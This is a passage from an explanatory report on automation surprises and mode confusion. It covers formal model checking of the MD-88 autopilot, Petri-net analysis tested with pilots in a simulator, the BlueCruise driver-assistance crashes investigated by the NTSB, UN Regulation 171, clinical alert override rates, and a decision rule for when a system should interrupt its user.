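The two new surprises are better evidence for the method than the first one. Rushby already knew about the original incident when he wrote his model. Palmer (1999) also knew about it when he wrote the model in *Murphi busts an altitude*, and his model failed on the sequence recorded in the simulator. The new surprises came from designs that no crew had flown. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with the autopilot's other goals, but they did not report the problem with altitude hold in their manual analysis.

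The last repair is weaker than the table suggests. Rushby chose it because it was simple, and noted that the best solution was not obvious. In his program, the rule that makes the autopilot ignore the button also leaves the pilot's model unchanged, so the search covers only a pilot who knows that the press did nothing. A real pilot who presses the button to cancel the capture might well believe that it worked. The autopilot would then have silently ignored a command, as the A300's did when the first officer at Nagoya pressed the trim switch.

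Rushby also tested a display by imagining a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed, and adding a light that is on when the capture is armed and off otherwise. If the pilot checks the light before every action, the model and the repaired autopilot agree after every action. The light therefore gives enough information to a pilot who looks at it, but eye tracking suggests that pilots often won't. In the original incident, a pilot who checked before every action would have had a tenth of a second to see the change.

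A display could also show pilots in advance what will end a mode. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends showing the current mode, its goals and the conditions under which the system will leave it. On the MD-88, the display would show that a new climb rate would cancel the 5,000-foot limit. Designers can take this information from the state table. Changing the logic still seems the better fix here, because it would have worked even if the captain had never looked at the display.

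Rushby said he had no idea whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot, since he only meant to explain the method. Manufacturers would need to start from the actual design. NASA has developed a tool for this called ADEPT. Designers use it to specify a system's logic, check it for gaps and ambiguities, and generate a simulation for people to try.

### Finding conflicts without a full mental model

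Nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby had to propose a plausible one. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais tried to avoid proposing one in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (2014). They assume that pilots understand the autopilot and know what its signals mean, but may miss some of the changes it makes.

A *Petri net* is a diagram made of places, transitions and tokens. A token in a place means that a condition is true, such as "the autopilot is holding level". A transition can occur only when every place leading into it has enough tokens. When it occurs, it removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places it leads to.

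Pizziol and colleagues use one token for the autopilot's state and another for what the pilot can know from their own actions and the signals they notice. When the pilot commands a change from level flight to a climb, both tokens move from "level" to "climb". If the autopilot starts a climb by itself and the pilot doesn't notice, only the autopilot's token moves. Any transition that needs both tokens at "level" can no longer occur. A computer can search for such dead transitions, so designers don't have to list every false belief a pilot might hold.

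In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol and colleagues applied Petri nets to the MD-88 incident and to a test flight of an unmanned helicopter in July 2011. The helicopter was flying to its first waypoint when rain began, and a safety pilot took over to land it. On the way down he unintentionally flew it over the waypoint. The software could not detect that he had switched to manual control, so it recorded the first leg as complete.

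When the rain stopped, the safety pilot switched the automation back on, and the helicopter set off for the second waypoint. The operators had expected it to resume the first leg, so they thought it had malfunctioned and began to panic. Nobody on the test team interpreted its behaviour correctly. In the Petri net, the software's token had moved to the second leg while the operators' token remained on the first.

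Pizziol and colleagues propose fixing a hidden transition by either requiring both parties to take part in the change or informing the one who did not make it. They consider informing less certain to work when that party is a person, who may miss or misread the message.

The method still depends on someone judging which signals pilots will miss. In the autopilot that Pizziol and colleagues later tested, one change turned the vertical speed figure red. They assumed pilots would not notice this change because the feedback was poor. The Petri net showed what would follow from that assumption, but testing the assumption required an experiment.

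### Ten pilots in Toulouse

For the experiment, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot based on several real ones. They analysed it and identified three transitions that would certainly lead to a deadlock if pilots missed them. Ten volunteer general aviation pilots, who fly light aircraft, then flew a 15-minute scenario containing all three transitions in a motion simulator in Toulouse. Their flying experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 hours.

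The researchers warned the pilots that unusual situations would occur, explained the autopilot's logic and gave each pilot an hour of training. During training, every pilot encountered all three situations, explained them and recovered from them.

The first situation came shortly after takeoff. A controller told the pilot to level off because another aircraft was 600 feet above, but the pilot's aircraft was close to its maximum speed for that phase of flight. A protection in the autopilot gave priority to the speed limit and made the aircraft climb towards the traffic to slow down.

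In the second, a brief gust pushed the aircraft over its speed limit as it approached 11,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft kept climbing. The overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm because the system could not play both at once.

The third situation combined two rules. The pilot was descending to 5,000 feet when a controller asked for more speed. The protection required a climb near the speed limit, but the target altitude was below the aircraft. The autopilot's rule for inconsistent settings was to level off.

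| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Detected it during the flight | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed when the pilot had set it to level off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected during a climb | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when the pilot had set it to descend | 9 | 8 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the first situation by slowing down in time, and another never flew fast enough to meet the third. Eight pilots climbed too high in the first situation. The paper reports that all eight said in interviews afterwards that they had been busy entering the controller's instructions and had noticed neither the mode change nor the altitude error. However, the researchers had recorded one of them as detecting the conflict during the flight.

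All ten noticed the second conflict because they were watching the altimeter as they approached their target. Three still handled it wrongly, although the fix was to press the autopilot button. Two of those three took a relevant action within ten seconds, so slow detection does not explain every failure.

According to the interviews, every pilot who faced the third conflict noticed that something was wrong, but only one said they understood it. The others said the autopilot had failed, though it had worked as designed. This gives some support to De Boer and Dekker's decision to treat many of the "system malfunctions" in their survey as gaps in pilots' understanding.

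Across the three situations, pilots resolved nine of 28 conflicts, despite having practised them shortly before. Pizziol and colleagues had therefore found real weaknesses in the design before anyone flew it. But the Petri net marked all three transitions in the same way, although pilots coped with one far better than with the others. The researchers could not have predicted from it that pilots would see the second conflict or misunderstand the third.

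The experiment also didn't test automatic mode changes that the analysis had judged harmless. Pilots might have missed those just as often, in which case the analysis would be a poor guide to which changes need attention. Every pilot met the situations in the same order, and the workload varied between situations, so the differences between situations may not come from the autopilot's logic alone. Airline pilots, who have more experience with automation and fly in pairs, might do better.

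### When the user's model is wrong

Even a complete search can miss a surprise because the user's model is unrealistic. Rushby's imagined pilot always knows which altitude is set and never confuses the vertical speed wheel with another control. Rushby acknowledges that his approach cannot detect problems caused by heavy demands on attention or by difficulty recalling the right mental model. It also does not account for how pilots form their models.

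Designers can reduce this risk by testing several models. Rushby suggests turning the instruction manual into a state machine and comparing it with the system, then removing the parts that pilots seldom use, which people tend to forget. He also suggests comparing a pilot's model of one aircraft with the behaviour of another. This could have revealed the difference between the Boeing 747 and the A300 that may have misled the captain at Nagoya. For home products, designers could ask people to predict what a device will do, as Yarosh and Zave did with door locks, and build the models from their answers.

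Designers who find a mismatch between a system's behaviour and its manuals are not obliged to fix it. On the 737 MAX, a model based on the manuals would not have matched the aircraft's behaviour once MCAS moved the stabiliser. Boeing already knew that the manuals left MCAS out, but it did not tell pilots.

### When there are too many states

Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states. A system with 25 independent on/off settings has about 34 million, and each extra setting doubles the number. When Rushby was writing, model checkers could routinely examine tens of millions of states one by one, and symbolic methods, which handle many states together, could often cover vastly more. Even so, recording altitude to the nearest foot up to 40,000 feet would multiply the number of states by 40,000.

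The usual solution is to simplify, for example by replacing the exact altitude with "near the target" or "not near". This fails when the surprise depends on the exact numbers. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, studied an incident on Tarom flight 381 involving an older version of Airbus's automatic speed protection. They found that model checking alone had difficulty with such a system, so they combined it with simulation, which can follow quantities such as speed as they change.

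Describing the user more fully can reveal problems that depend on what the person is trying to do, but it also adds states to search. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, used separate models for the person's mission and tasks, the interface, the automation and the surroundings, and each model multiplies the number of combinations.

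Writing the formal models also takes skilled work, and language models may reduce that work. *PAT-Agent* (2025) describes a method that produces a formal model from an ordinary description and repairs it using the checker's results. In its example, a generated model of a car allowed driving to start with nobody detected inside. The checker caught this, but the translation from the description may have introduced the error. A translation error could just as easily hide a real design fault.

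*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies a similar approach to an autonomous underwater vehicle, generating a state machine from its requirements and checking that the machine cannot get stuck. Both projects compare a machine with its requirements, so the MD-88's autopilot could have passed such a test if nobody had thought to require that a new climb rate preserve the altitude limit. Someone still has to write down what the pilot expects before designers can find that surprise.

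### When a system has no list of modes

Pizziol and colleagues can model an autopilot because its behaviour is "known, discrete and deterministic". Systems that learn from data, such as language models, may not meet any of these conditions. Nobody writes a table of how a language model will respond to each pair of conflicting instructions, and its response can change with how the instructions are worded.

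Designers can still check the ordinary software around a learned component. Suppose a thermostat learns its evening schedule from the household's habits. Its designer can't list every schedule it might learn, but can let the learned part choose any temperature at any time in the model, just as Rushby's program lets the pilot press any button. A model checker can then test whether the supplier's cap always applies, and whether the screen shows a reason whenever the heating target differs from the resident's setting. If both conditions hold for every possible choice, they will hold whatever the thermostat learns. The resident may still be surprised by the schedule itself, because the designer has no fixed rule to compare with the resident's expectations.

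## Why do drivers misjudge what driver assistance is doing?

A car with *partial driving automation* steers itself and controls its own speed, but its driver must keep watching the road and take over when the automation reaches its limits. Lane centring steers the car, while adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car behind slower traffic. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes the combination as Level 2 automation. Drivers may lose track of the system's modes, even though designers can list them, because a single input can stop one function and leave the other running.

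### What the pedals and steering wheel do

The European Union approves cars with these systems under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation gives the driver's input priority over the system's, but the result depends on which control the driver uses.

| What the driver does | What gives way | How assistance returns |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control | Only after a separate action by the driver |
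| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed control | By itself, up to the maximum speed in force |
| Steers | Lane centring | Not specified |
| Switches the system off | Both | Only when the driver deliberately switches it on |

Suppose a driver has set her car's speed control to 100 km/h. She presses the accelerator to pass a lorry, and when she lifts her foot the car settles back to 100. Later she brakes to 80 to let someone merge. When she releases the brake, the car does not return to 100, although it may still be steering. If she expects the brake to work like the accelerator, the car will lose speed in fast traffic. If she expects the accelerator to cancel speed control, it will resume unexpectedly when she lifts her foot, as Degani's cruise control did at his exit.

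Drivers can override lane centring by steering, and the force needed must not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. Manufacturers may let drivers make small corrections, for example to avoid a pothole, without losing the assistance.

Ford's BlueCruise allows this kind of correction. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV. That version has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a hands-required mode for other roads with suitable lane markings. Drivers must watch the road in both modes. Steering within the lane leaves hands-free mode active, but accelerating past 80 mph switches the car to hands-required mode. This is an indirect mode transition because the driver wanted more speed and now also has to hold the wheel. The instrument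 panel shows a different icon for each mode.

The car's response to stationary vehicles is harder to discover. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when the car is traveling above 65 mph, unless the sensors have previously registered that vehicle as moving. Ford wanted to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking, since the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention this rule. A driver who has watched the car slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times could reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped car too.

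The Mach-E also has automatic emergency braking, a separate function. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react to a stationary vehicle when the car is traveling at high speed in the dark.

### Two crashes in eight days

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode, travelling at about 75 mph, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E in the same mode, travelling at about 72 mph, hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The NTSB found no record that either Mach-E or its driver had braked or steered to avoid the collision.

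The San Antonio driver had been following directions to a charging station. The NTSB estimated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second, and otherwise looked at the central screen.

The Mach-E tracks the driver's gaze with a camera, and it alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. It issues an alert when the driver looks away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. The system therefore classed him as attentive in the last five seconds and gave no further alert. The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment, which may explain why he had stopped there.

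In Philadelphia, alcohol had impaired the Mach-E's driver, and cannabis may have made this worse. She was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and was probably using her phone. Investigators later had someone in a similar car hold a phone on top of the steering wheel and look at it. The camera system recorded that person as looking through the windshield.

The NTSB attributed both crashes to drivers who relied too much on the automation and so failed to respond. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and for letting them set the speed-limit assistance up to 20 mph over the limit. Ford told CNN that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford's statement does not answer the NTSB's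 criticisms, which are about how Ford designed the system to work.

### Was it mode confusion?

The investigation did not establish that either driver was confused about the mode. The San Antonio driver told police that BlueCruise had been engaged. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and alerted him to hold the wheel. Both times it detected his hands within two seconds.

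The driver declined the NTSB's requests for an interview, and it is unknown what he expected the car to do about a stopped vehicle. His recorded glances can't show whether he misunderstood the mode and believed the car would brake, or knew it might not and took a risk by looking at the map anyway.

In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) warn researchers against inferring confusion from behaviour alone and recommend combining several measures. They give the example of a driver who answers a text message while partial automation is on. The driver may believe that the car is doing all the driving, or may know that it isn't and decide to reply anyway. Trust, workload and distraction also affect what drivers do. A driver with a mistaken belief may still behave correctly, by chance or because the display prompts it.

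Surveys can blur the same distinction. In July 2026 Reuters reported on a survey funded by Brembo, a brake manufacturer. Of more than 1,000 transport specialists, 30% named "human misunderstanding or misuse" of driver assistance as the leading cause of road safety problems. That answer covers both drivers who do not know what the system does and drivers who know but ignore it. Better explanations might help the first group but would do little for the second.

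### What drivers told Ford

Studies in which Ford asked drivers what they believed provide more direct evidence of misunderstanding. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* described confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, when Ford was developing BlueCruise.

In 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' driver assistance system. One in four believed that the system would bring the car back if it veered out of its lane, when in fact the driver has to do that. Four in five missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later warnings.

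Ford tested its own system on a California highway in 2019, and 60% of drivers held the same mistaken belief about leaving the lane. More than half failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts. The two studies used different roads and products at different stages of development, so they cannot show which company's system was clearer.

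Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before the 2021 launch. It said nearly all participants in pre-launch testing understood the critical parts of the system after one drive, and that it had since seen no signs of confusion in customer feedback or its own research. General Motors said the 2018 results did not reflect its current system.

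The old figures do not measure how many owners misunderstand BlueCruise today. But a test after one drive is also unlikely to show whether drivers understand rare situations, such as approaching a stopped car at 70 mph, or whether they will remember months later.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has received more than 2,000 reports from drivers about problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other automated driving features. Ford said about three dozen of the reports involved crashes, nine of those with hands-free BlueCruise. A report may describe a fault, a misunderstanding or a feature the driver dislikes, so the total does not measure how many drivers misunderstood the system.

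Crash counts have a different weakness, because manufacturers do not always find out about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum.

One disputed case involves a Ford engineer and her husband, who was driving their F-150 pickup near Toledo, Ohio, in May 2025. By their account, he tapped the brakes as he entered an exit ramp, but the truck accelerated, hit a guardrail and rolled over. She told Ford that they had been using BlueCruise and that he had tried to turn it off because the truck was drifting out of its lane.

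Ford said the truck's data showed that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control was active in the 20 seconds before the crash, and that the accelerator was fully pressed. It attributed any confusion to the driver's use of the pedals. The driver blamed a cruise control malfunction when he contested his traffic ticket, and later paid a fine on a reduced charge. The claim that the truck accelerated in response to the brake remains an allegation.

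### Does a richer display help?

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested whether a display helped drivers follow mode changes by comparing it with a plainer one. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 came to a French simulator for three sessions over three weeks. They first read a tutorial on the system's limits, then drove a car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

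Lane centring stopped automatically in sharp bends or where the lane markings had worn away, and restarted once conditions allowed. Cruise control kept running in the meantime, so the driver had to notice the change, steer, and realise that the car was still controlling its speed.

Half the drivers had a basic display that showed which functions were on. The other half had a *multimodal* interface, which used sight, sound and touch, and also showed how close the automation was to its limits. A yellow cloud appeared on the instrument panel as a limit approached, then grew and turned red when the limit was close, with a message giving the cause and what to do. Two descending notes meant that lane centring had stopped, and three meant that both functions had. The steering wheel was stiffer while the automation was steering and jerked when the automation stopped steering.

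| Measure | Multimodal group compared with the basic group |
|---|---|
| Attention: looking at the instruments before the automation stopped | More before sharp bends and missing lane markings; no clear difference in fog or traffic jams |
| Mode awareness: 12 questions on what the system does | Better on two, about limits in bends and in traffic jams |
| Mode awareness: control of the car after the automation stopped | Closer to the lane's centre in fog; no clear difference elsewhere |
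| Trust: change from first to last mixed drive, on a ten-point scale | Median rise of 1 point, against 0 |
| Workload, out of 60 | 21.6, against 16.2 |

The interface drew attention to the instruments in two of the four situations, but drivers did not learn from it which function had stopped. One question was whether the cruise control also switches off in sharp bends, which it does not. After the last drive, the multimodal group averaged 5.05 out of 10 for accuracy and the basic group 6.00, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups had read the tutorial and driven through many sharp bends.

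The multimodal group knew more about the system's limits in bends but did not steer more accurately there. In fog it steered more accurately, although it had not looked at the instruments more or scored better on the questions about fog. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers may have seen the coloured cloud in peripheral vision without reading the message. (The paper's text swaps the two groups' figures for fog, but its table supports the finding of better steering.) Where lane markings were missing, practice seemed to matter more than the interface, as the average distance from the lane's centre fell from 1.42 to 1.07 metres across both groups.

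Monsaingeon and colleagues regard the rise in trust as a benefit that could make the technology more acceptable. The BlueCruise crashes are a reason for caution, because drivers whose trust grows faster than their ability to take over could come to rely on the system too much. Their study did not test whether this happened.

The study has other limits. An event occurred every 90 seconds, far more often than on most real drives, and drivers may have learned what to look for from the repeated questionnaire. The multimodal interface combined several signals, so the results don't show which of them had an effect. Plum and Shi's warning also applies to the driving measure, because a driver may know that lane centring has stopped and still steer badly in fog.

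### What the rules require drivers to see

Regulation 171 requires systems to inform drivers of any manoeuvre under way or planned, and of whether assistance is active or on stand-by. Systems must also inform drivers when they reach or approach one of their limits, when they have failed, and when the driver needs to act. The signals must be clear and timely, with urgent ones first, and the controls and displays must not cause mode confusion with other systems in the car.

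The regulation has specific rules for some conflicts. If the driver commands a lane change and the system suppresses it, the system must show a light and also either make a sound or vibrate.

If a driver sets 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 110 and the limit then falls to 80, the regulation requires the system to adopt 80 as its new maximum. The system must display the limit continuously and announce the change with a sound or vibration, though the driver may turn that signal off permanently. The manufacturer may also have the system ask the driver to confirm the change before it takes effect. If the limit later returns to 110, the regulation does not specify whether the car should go back to 100, so two approved cars may behave differently.

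The list of required information does not include driver override as a separate state. The system may stay in active mode while the driver presses the accelerator, so a display could show "active" both when the system is controlling the speed and when it will resume control only after the driver releases the pedal. Such a display would still have helped Degani, but it would not show that the car is about to slow down or speed up by itself.

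The US has no equivalent federal guidelines for partial automation. In its March 2026 findings, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to issue some and NHTSA to require driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away from the road. Regulation 171 already requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated glances, although it lets a glance of 0.2 seconds count as renewed attention in some situations. Ford's system let drivers set a standing margin above the speed limit, which Regulation 171 does not allow.

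GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a listing on a website that tracks vehicle rules, includes a proposal dated 14 April 2026 to clarify the regulation's original text. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a broader proposal that would let systems withhold requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. Both went to a UN working party's session in May and are listed as under formal review, not adopted.

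Under the 2024 text, a system must ask drivers to put their hands back on the wheel within five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that they are watching the road. Without that request, driving would be more comfortable, but drivers would lose a regular reminder that they are still responsible. Designers would also need other ways to signal a mode change, because a driver who is not holding the wheel cannot feel it stiffen or vibrate.

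## When is an announcement worth the interruption?

A sound or vibration can alert drivers to a mode change they would otherwise miss, but drivers may learn to ignore a car that signals every change. Whether a system should announce how it resolved a conflict depends on what the user could lose by not knowing and on what harm the interruption could do.

### The case for feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that poor feedback was to blame for accidents in high-risk industries, not the "overautomation" that many people cited in the 1980s. Automation could by then take over routine work, but it could not handle every abnormal event or keep people informed while it worked.

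One of his examples is a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, which left the crew too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

On another flight, the autopilot compensated for a fuel leak by gradually turning the control wheel. The flight engineer noticed that one tank was losing fuel although the engines were drawing from another. He did not know why, but he mentioned it, which led the captain to look around the cockpit and see the turned wheel. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll.

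Both autopilots' silent corrections hid a growing problem, though neither autopilot had conflicting instructions. Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the cause.

Norman also describes a 1979 commuter flight to show that people can cause the same problem without automation. The captain had become incapacitated during the approach and may already have been dead when the first officer said the aircraft was too low. The captain did not answer, but he rarely did, so the silence did not alarm the first officer, and the aircraft crashed.

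The crew in the fuel leak could have seen the wheel turning, so the information was displayed but not announced. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal simulator replay of the leak, and the flight engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the report of the incident.

Norman wanted cockpit automation to give continual, unobtrusive feedback, similar to the talk between crew members, rather than more alarms, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. He criticised designs in which each instrument sounds a buzzer when a single value crosses a threshold, and he warned against automation that behaves like a "back-seat driver". A programmer could easily add a warning for unusual wheel movement, but the next problem might involve a different system.

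*Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, concerns systems that have the authority to act but give people little sign of what they are doing. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air disagreed, but the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

An automated system that announces only the actions it classes as doubtful will not announce the errors it cannot detect. On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor showed that the nose was too high, and MCAS was right to push it down given that reading. The nose was actually at a normal angle, but the crew had neither the knowledge nor the signals to work out that MCAS was moving it.

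### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospital staff have extensive experience with the drawbacks of interruptions. When a clinician orders a drug, prescribing software may warn that it could interact with another drug or that the patient's record lists an allergy. The clinician can change the order or override the alert.

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%. The studies vary so much that neither average is a good prediction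 for a particular hospital.

A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. If most of a system's alerts are irrelevant, a rested clinician will override most of them on the first day. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one had an explicit measure of alert fatigue, the number of alerts. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes.

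Clinicians often have good reasons to override alerts. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Other alerts reach people at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that interrupts doctors if they start reviewing a patient's medicines before the pharmacist has finished.

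But some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, classed 158 of 496 overrides as inappropriate. In 45 of these, the drug combination could have caused a sharp fall in blood pressure.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides. The table below uses its figures for one study of outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate.

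| Type of alert | Overridden | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. They were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, so a hospital that tracked only override rates would have missed the difference.

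Ray and colleagues discuss the same study and doubt that fatigue explains the pattern, because they would expect tired clinicians to override all types of alert at similar rates. These clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, or the explanations in the alerts may have been poor. If so, sending fewer alerts would not solve the problem.

One study's figures do not apply everywhere. Across the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, which differed in their alerts, patients and criteria, reviewers considered from 0% to 95% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate.

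Poly and colleagues report an intensive-care study that found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate alert overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Obeying the alerts would not necessarily have prevented all the extra events, because the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

Trials that compare care with and without alerts provide a more direct test. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing, but they did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds ratio for those interactions was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the data are compatible with a large benefit or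 a moderate increase in harm.

More specific alerts may do better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down those drugs. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had a previous record of such a drug, while the published counts imply that they accepted 96% of the rest. An alert seems to have much more effect when the clinician has not already made the same decision and seen the patient tolerate it.

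### When there is no alert

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes *compliance*, acting on an alert, from *reliance*, trusting that all is well when there is no alert. Someone can do one without the other. For example, a nurse may ignore most of a monitor's alarms but still assume that a quiet monitor means a stable patient.

False alarms mainly weaken compliance. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and overlook important ones. Missed events weaken reliance, but only if people find out about them. On the Royal Majesty, the officers had no reason to distrust the silent position alarm until the ship ran aground.

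*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* applies the term "automation bias" to misplaced trust in both alerts and silence. In the weak form, people follow the system without checking readily available evidence. In the strong form, they follow it even though they know of evidence against it. An announcement can help with the weak form by giving people a reason to check, but it may do little for the strong form, where people already know of the contrary evidence.

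A system that announces only some conflicts also makes its silence harder to interpret. If a thermostat announces every cap on the heating, a resident who hears nothing can conclude that there is no cap. If it announces only the caps likely to matter, silence could mean either no cap or a minor one. At Nagoya, the A300's whooler sounded when a pilot moved the stabiliser but not when the autopilot did, so silence was no evidence that the stabiliser was still.

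Designers can reduce this ambiguity by telling users which conflicts the system will not announce and recording those conflicts where users can find them.

### Why a good detector can produce mostly useless alerts

Suppose a system resolves 10,000 conflicts, and only 1% of them matter, meaning that the user would have chosen a different resolution. Its detector catches 95% of the conflicts that matter but also fires on 10% of the rest.

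| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict matters | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Conflict does not matter | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alerts, or about 9%, concern a conflict that matters. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are 99 unimportant conflicts for every important one, so even a small error rate on the unimportant ones produces most of the alerts. Users therefore have little reason to expect any particular alert to be useful. They do have good reason to rely on the absence of an alert, since only five of the 8,915 conflicts without one matter.

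If *b* is the share of conflicts that matter, and the detector fires on a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that matter is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Increasing *s* to 100% leaves this share at about 9%, but reducing *f* from 10% to 1% increases it to 49%.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more of the important conflicts, but it may still be worthwhile. Suppose users of the original system are so tired of alerts that they act on only one in five, regardless of importance. They would correct 19 of the 100 important conflicts. If a stricter detector caught only 60 of those conflicts but its users acted on four alerts in five, they would correct 48. Real users are more selective, as clinicians were with different types of alert, so the example probably exaggerates the difference.

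### A rule for interrupting

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how software can decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and drafted an appointment. If it was lower, LookOut asked the user, and if it was lower still, LookOut waited.

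The boundaries depend on the value of each outcome. Suppose doing what the user wants is worth 1 and doing the opposite is worth 0, whether that means acting or waiting. Asking is worth 0.8 in either case, because it leads to the right result but takes some of the user's time. If *q* is the probability that the user wants the action, acting has an expected value of *q*, waiting has 1 − *q*, and asking has 0.8. LookOut should then wait when *q* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8.

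These values change with the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be more certain that the user wants the action before taking it. Horvitz also found that users needed more time to read long messages before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. If the user did not answer a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

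A similar calculation can help decide whether to announce a resolution the system has already chosen. The system should announce it when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the user would have chosen otherwise, *r* is the chance that the alert then leads to a correction, *L* is the loss a correction avoids, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. The user pays *c* every time but benefits only when the resolution was wrong and the alert leads to a correction.

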